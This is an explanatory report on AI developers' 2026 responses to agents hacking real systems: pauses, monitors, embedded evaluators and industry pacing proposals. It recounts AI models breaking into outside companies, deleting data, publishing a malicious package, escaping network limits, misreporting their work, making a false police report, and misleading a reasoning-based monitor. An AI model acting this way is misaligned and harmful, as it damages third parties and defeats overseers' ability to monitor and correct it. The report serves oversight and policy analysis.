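| OpenAI | Training, evaluations and tool use involving its most capable models | About four weeks, from 25 September | Work resumed by 23 October, with no internet access in frontier training |
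| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July, over by 31 August | Tests resumed under stricter rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |

### OpenAI's first pause and new monitoring

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked the other workloads one at a time. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also quarantined the prototype behind most of the attack.

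The attack was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its risk policy, and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the statement that AI employees had signed in July. But a source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how the AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The attack probably mattered a good deal, though OpenAI might have slowed some of this work anyway.

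OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it processes. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

The most severe alerts go to safety, security and research staff at once. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In August, OpenAI still relied on staff to carry out this pause, although Nolan describes it as automatic. Fully automatic shutdown was a longer-term goal.

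OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI also began rewarding models in training for stopping safely or reporting a broken task, which addresses the impossible tasks that led to the July agents' behavior.

### Anthropic finds incidents of its own

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had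 managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic later raised the count to four incidents and seven runs after finding transcripts that its first search had missed. It found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Anthropic found nothing else as severe.

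Some press accounts give different totals because they include a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios reported that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, most by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In all four of Anthropic's own incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open:

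- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
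- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

These models worked alone and did not have to escape from a sandbox. Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because that model carried on in most of its reruns.

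Anthropic's first account, like OpenAI's, was therefore too favourable to the company. Anthropic corrected it voluntarily, but outsiders would have struggled to find the error without the transcripts.

The Mythos 5 case also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the attack because Mythos 5's notes led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's system may be harder to mislead than a monitor that relies on written reasoning, because it also examines the model's internal activity and actions.

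By 10 August, Meta had also reported sandbox escapes during internal testing, according to Axios. Much less is publicly known about Meta's case, and it is unclear whether the company slowed any work in response.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a detector the company built for its hacking tests during the pause. The detector blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should stop an agent sooner than a rule that gives staff 30 minutes to decide. Anthropic also put a modified version of the detector into its higher-risk training environments.

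The company also set rules for outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before a test begins, partners should have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They should also check that every task has a solution and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic's earlier prompts had told Claude only that it had no internet access, which was false.

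In an experiment, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the July attack on Hugging Face, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It had behaved much better before the extra training. This strengthens the case that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but it cannot show how much OpenAI's own training contributed to the July attack.

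Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before July. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the reassigned teams had met their security targets by early summer. Anthropic made these changes because its models and its own use of agents were outgrowing its defences, though press reports often list them alongside the August pauses.

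In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken more unintended actions during tests and internal use. Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than the earlier break-ins.

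Anthropic's response was nevertheless stricter than the August rules, which had allowed internet access in tests that needed it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access lowers the risk to outsiders, but it may also make the tests less realistic, so they could miss behaviour that appears only when a model can reach real websites.

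### OpenAI's second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an internal OpenAI model bypassed a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

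The new monitors had worked, and by then OpenAI had added at least some automatic shutdown. The delay came after the alert. If the alert was among the most severe, staff should have stopped the run within half an hour.

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI's incident report links the decision to the escape of 20 September. The company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by 23 October the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most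 advanced models, after barring internet access in frontier training.

During this pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. Both failings resemble the agents' behaviour in July. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (TheZvi, *AI #195*).

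Giving up a planned launch is stronger evidence of restraint than a short training pause, because customers and investors can see the loss. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as a failure, and a rival with a similar model would have been free to release its own.

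### Outside assessors and the three dismissals

Both companies gave outsiders more access in the autumn than METR had received in August. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

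On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter after a serious incident, when other developers might need to check their own systems quickly.

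Assessors also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

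The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In their joint letter, the researchers maintain that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

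Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work they thought was necessary for safety. OpenAI did not say what information they had mishandled, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

The dismissals could make OpenAI's assessors less useful, whoever is right about them. METR's August investigation relied partly on conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and the three who were dismissed fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow may now tell assessors less. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces this problem by explicitly permitting employees to share confidential information.

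### What the changes cost, and whether rivals gained

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. It missed an October launch by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, though GPT-6.2 Astra followed within weeks. Anthropic has not said how much its pauses cost either, and the main known setback to its products, a halt to most new features, came in the spring.

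There is little evidence that rivals used the pauses to gain ground. OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused during some of the same summer weeks, which limited what either could gain from the other's delay. Much of their work also continued during the pauses. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then new Sol and Luna models. Gangwar (2026) calls this rate of release "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

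OpenAI's second pause is a better test, because it lasted about four weeks and Anthropic is not known to have paused training at the same time. OpenAI still released a new model the month after training resumed. A rival may have gained a few weeks on its unreleased models, but outsiders could not have seen that gain.

Critics doubt that the companies gave up much. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accuses them of paying "lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

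The pauses led to real improvements in monitoring and testing, so Gizmodo's criticism is too harsh. Adler's criticism is harder to answer, because each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Neither company has had to maintain a pause while a rival visibly overtook it.

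## What have developers asked for or agreed to together?

By early December 2026, AI developers had called for ways to slow down together and signed a voluntary safety accord, but no two of them had publicly agreed to limit how fast they advance AI. Anthropic and OpenAI first raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face. More people took up the idea after the attack, and by the end of November both companies were proposing limits for the whole industry.

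Four tests help in comparing the steps they took:

- Is there a stated limit on AI development, or a trigger for one?
- Does it bind more than one developer?
- Can outsiders verify that developers are keeping to it?
- Does a developer that breaks it face a consequence?

A pacing agreement needs at least a limit and two developers bound by it. Verification and consequences for breaking the limit affect whether a rival could safely rely on the agreement.

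### The June posts

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. It is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. One of Anthropic's fears was that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as each model built the next, until people lost control.

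Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, thought that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They said this would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

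Favaro and Clark expected this to be harder than controlling missiles. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its equipment has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement on a complex technology, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. A pause by one company could start immediately, but they thought it would mostly change which company was ahead.

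Scientific American called Anthropic's warning "politically fraught" because the company wanted to slow a race in which it was a front-runner. Its offer to slow down depended on a verification system that did not exist. In the meantime, the company promised research and conversations with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist made a similar suggestion four days later. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not explain who would decide when a slowdown was needed. The suggestion takes up one paragraph of a post that is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

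In the same post, Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. They expected AI systems, working with human researchers, to do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They saw no contradiction, because they thought people would need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. But automated research was what worried Anthropic most, and the two companies' later proposals treat it differently.

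The posts show that both companies had endorsed a joint slowdown about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face, so the idea did not come from the July attack. Neither company had offered to be the first to accept a limit.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

The employees' statement of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), makes a single request, that the US government "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools" the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers argue that society may need the option to buy time.

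The signers asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, put it more strongly in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, telling Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause". He explained that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

The number of signers grew quickly. The Next Web counted 1,134 on 28 July, the statement's website showed 1,171 at one point, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise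 the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

People this senior help decide what their companies train, so their support counts for more than an ordinary petition. But they signed as employees and did not commit any company to anything.

They also had different reasons for signing. In a comment on the statement's website, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies to coordinate to slow it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one after a crisis, The Decoder reports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

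John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. A list of signatures can realistically do that. But senior staff at each company still could not tell whether a rival would slow down when it mattered, particularly since Gao and Sawyer had signed the same statement.

Schulman also hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, though the statement itself does not include that request.

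It is hard to say how much the July attack contributed to the statement. The statement does not mention the attack, and its argument about automated research closely resembles the one Anthropic had made in June. The organisers may also have started before OpenAI's admission, since they had so many signatures a week after it. But Nolan found widespread alarm about the attack inside the companies. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, cited in her comment results from ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents had been taking. David Krueger, who founded the AI nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with several causes, which seems the most likely explanation.

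### The state lawmakers' call

Bores and four other lawmakers, rather than the companies themselves, proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework on 3 September. All five had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois or California. They cited recent reports of agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

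The lawmakers wanted the companies to set up the framework immediately, without waiting for the government, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not regard the framework as a substitute for legislation. The employees, by contrast, had asked the government to develop the tools for slowing down.

The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They proposed that it end when safety work has overtaken the race for capability. That end point is more definite than anything in the employees' statement, but there is no accepted way to compare the two kinds of progress. The plan is also legally weak, because a framework that rivals negotiate directly carries the greatest antitrust risk, and state legislators cannot promise that federal authorities will not challenge the framework. No developer appears to have taken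 it up under that name.

### The chief executives' statements of 12 September

Nine days later, a chief executive argued publicly for slowing down now. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its own successors.

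Amodei acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little, but the thought of more capable agents that were just as misaligned alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is a guess about how fast AI abilities will grow, and the July attack gives it only limited support because the agents did not attempt anything on that scale.

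Amodei noted that Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. If they all did, one company's accident could change the whole industry's behaviour.

Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
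2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to using the evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Amodei gave no figure for the limits in the second step. He also used "pacing" in a fairly mild sense. Companies would keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. How much this slowed companies down would depend on what counted as adequate.

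Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he believed that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause. It also implies that slowing down only became worthwhile once developers had built models capable of something like the July attack, and people who wanted a pause in 2023 are unlikely to accept that.

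Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

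OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said it had been one of the main topics at OpenAI for several weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times and TechCrunch. He called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would do the same, and welcomed federal safety standards.

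The promises on evaluators were the firmest result. Each company could keep its promise without the other, and both later signed agreements with METR. It makes sense to have evaluators in place first, because a limit on development would mean little if nobody could check compliance. But in September the companies still had no shared limit.

The July attack was again only one influence. ABC News reports that the chief executives' agreement came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Financial incentives worked against agreement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it raised $81 billion in November. OpenAI postponed its own share sale until after 2026 while it continued its safety work.

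Some observers doubted the agreement would lead to much. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, particularly under a plan from the company that was winning the race. Karpf's objection is a good reason to want somebody other than the companies to set the limits, although a plan can be sound even if its author benefits from it.

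### Safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In mid-September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). He compared the work to how airlines and aircraft makers have cooperated on safety for decades while competing for customers. He said collective safety mattered more than first getting an antitrust exemption.

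The timing suggests that the work began in late July or August, after OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack. Little is known about what the work covers. Lehane did not say the companies had discussed limits on training. His comparison points towards sharing methods and warnings, as aviation companies can do after a crash without agreeing to build fewer aircraft.

The legislation under discussion would also mainly have helped companies share information. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited antitrust exemption for companies that exchange data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. OpenAI said it was willing to support other bipartisan bills to limit catastrophic AI incidents, but Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to pass any of them before the end of the year.

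### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Most of the companies sent their chief executives to the meeting, but OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

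The signers promised four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, including internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. The Accord created no legally binding rules for the time being, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). But webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it left room for later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

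This was a notable change for the administration. Two weeks earlier, according to Kitson, Trump had dismissed warnings about existential threats from AI as fabrications. The Accord also covered Meta and Google, whose commitments had been less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nvidia's signature could matter later, since any limit on computing power would need companies that sell chips to cooperate.

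However, the Accord did very little to slow AI down. None of its reported terms restricts what a company may train or how soon it may release a model, so a company could comply with all of them and still speed up its progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Trump backed the construction of more data centres on the same day.

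Amodei later gave the Accord some credit for advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a White House plan from the same month for a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. The hotline is a small start on the international part of his plan. It could help one government learn of an incident like the July attack sooner, but it would not limit either country's developers.

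### The proposals of late November

The most specific proposal so far came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) outlined a possible US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, to pace the frontier, Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

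Under the speed limit, a developer that builds a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An authorised regulator could extend the wait. These details come from InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report in Chinese. Researchers would use the time to study the new model and strengthen its safeguards before it was used to develop the next one.

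Suppose a developer needs 60 days to build each model with help from the previous one. If the developer could do nothing useful during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 120 days, and a 90-day wait to 150. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working.

The wait matters more as AI development speeds up. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. The rule would not limit how much each generation could improve, so a developer might respond by making larger jumps.

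Anthropic is trying a shorter version by itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. In the same example, the pause would lengthen a 60-day cycle by less than a quarter. Amodei accepts that it is a small first step, but argues that it rules out the fastest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor the moment training ends. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January.

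A law would have to close some gaps. If the wait starts only when training ends, a developer might use an unfinished version before then. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. And research often serves two purposes, since a method that makes agents more reliable can make them both safer and more useful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports some of Amodei's legislative ideas, including that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause. But he considers Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei believes a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The pull towards superintelligence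 may well be stronger, because a rival can copy a safety practice and still keep racing to build it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic still differ

Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed two principles for the whole industry: a limit, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models.

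By this point the two companies agreed that some limits should apply to every frontier developer, but they proposed different ones. Amodei's wait would follow every major advance, even if the new model seemed harmless, while OpenAI's limit would depend on how intelligent the model was. A wait is easier to check, because an inspector mainly needs to know when training finished and what the developer then used the model for. A limit on intelligence targets the danger more directly, but it cannot work until developers agree on how to measure intelligence.

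Pachocki had suggested a measure on 22 November. According to InfoQ, he wanted the industry to use *perplexity* as a common yardstick for AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 2 has a perplexity of 2.

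Perplexity is a single number, and an auditor could test every company's models on the same unpublished text, adjusting for the different ways models divide text into tokens. Unlike ExploitGym, it also gives agents no obvious test to cheat on. But it would probably miss much of what made the July agents dangerous. OpenAI traced their persistence and their habit of working together to reinforcement learning, and neither trait necessarily makes a model better at predicting text. A pacing agreement based only on perplexity could therefore have allowed the research prototype that did most of the damage.

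Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (8 December 2026) reports that the companies are sharing data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree on how to measure this and when to slow down. The disagreement could be hard to settle because each company has a reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look further from the threshold for slowing down.

Even if developers agreed on a measure, they would still have to decide what a developer must do on reaching the limit. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the share of computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in one week, but other models received enough extra to offset about 85% of the reduction, 凤凰网科技 reports. That was reasonable if only Astra was dangerous, but under a pacing agreement a rival might object that the company had hardly slowed down.

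Automated research is another likely source of disagreement. OpenAI wants AI systems to do much more of its research, partly to speed up alignment work. Amodei's wait would restrict only capability research, so a new model could help with alignment straight away. Whether OpenAI could accept the wait may depend on how clearly the two kinds of research can be separated.

### Does any step amount to a pacing agreement?

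The table applies the four tests to each step. "Proposed" means that somebody has suggested the feature but it is not in force.

| Step in 2026 | Limit or trigger? | More than one developer bound? | Outside verification? | Consequence for breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts, June | No | No | Anthropic's condition for slowing down | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July | No | No | Tools requested | No |
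| State lawmakers' call, 3 September | Left to the companies | Proposed | Proposed | None stated |
| Chief executives' statements, 12 September | Proposed, without a figure | No | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI separately | No |
| Talks between three developers, September | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Yes, but only morally | Yes, outside audits | None in law |
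| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Yes | No | Possible through METR | None stated |
| Amodei's proposed law, 30 November | Proposed, 60 to 90 days | Proposed | Proposed | Would depend on the law |
| OpenAI's two principles, 30 November | Proposed | Proposed | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these steps is an agreement on pace. The White House Accord binds several developers, at least morally, but does not limit their pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the company slightly, but it could drop the wait at any time without breaking a promise to any rival.

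The plaintiffs who sued four AI companies in September would say the companies have agreed on a limit, but the public statements they cite contain no shared limit. The companies could have a private understanding, but it would be a poor basis for trust because no outsider could check it.

A modest pacing agreement would require little beyond what already exists. OpenAI could adopt the 14-day wait for as long as Anthropic kept to it, and METR, which has staff or agreements at both companies, could check that they complied. If one company broke the agreement, the other could end its own wait, which would be a weak but real penalty. The two companies would still need to agree on what counts as a new frontier model, and their lawyers would have to decide whether even a two-week promise between competitors was worth the antitrust risk.

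## Have accidents in other fields led rivals to cooperate?

Accidents have led rivals in other industries to cooperate on safety, though not usually to slow down. American nuclear utilities set up a strict inspection system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it still operates. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, but it had no measurable environmental benefit in its early years. The closest precedent for an agreement on pace is a 1974 pause in genetic research, which scientists agreed to before anything had gone wrong.

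### Three Mile Island and the nuclear inspectors

On 28 March 1979, equipment broke down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of a reactor core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that human errors had made the accident much worse. It wanted strict regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this.

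Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices at American nuclear utilities before the Three Mile Island accident. Each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". But the public and the government judged the industry as a whole, so a careless utility could ruin a careful one in another state. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling pointed out that the reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years. It studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) closely after the 2010 spill to see whether oil companies could copy it.

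INPO inspects every plant about once every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. Borrowing staff gave INPO expertise that government agencies struggle to afford, and the visitors could take good ideas back to their own utilities.

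At a private meeting each year, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives the grade every site received, from 1 (the best) to 5. A chief executive whose site received a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. Chief executives sometimes lend staff to a struggling plant because its failure would hurt them too.

Companies risk closure as well as embarrassment, because INPO tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems, and the NRC can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart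 the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds a financial incentive by charging lower premiums to plants with the best INPO grades. It also requires utilities to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover, and none has tried to leave.

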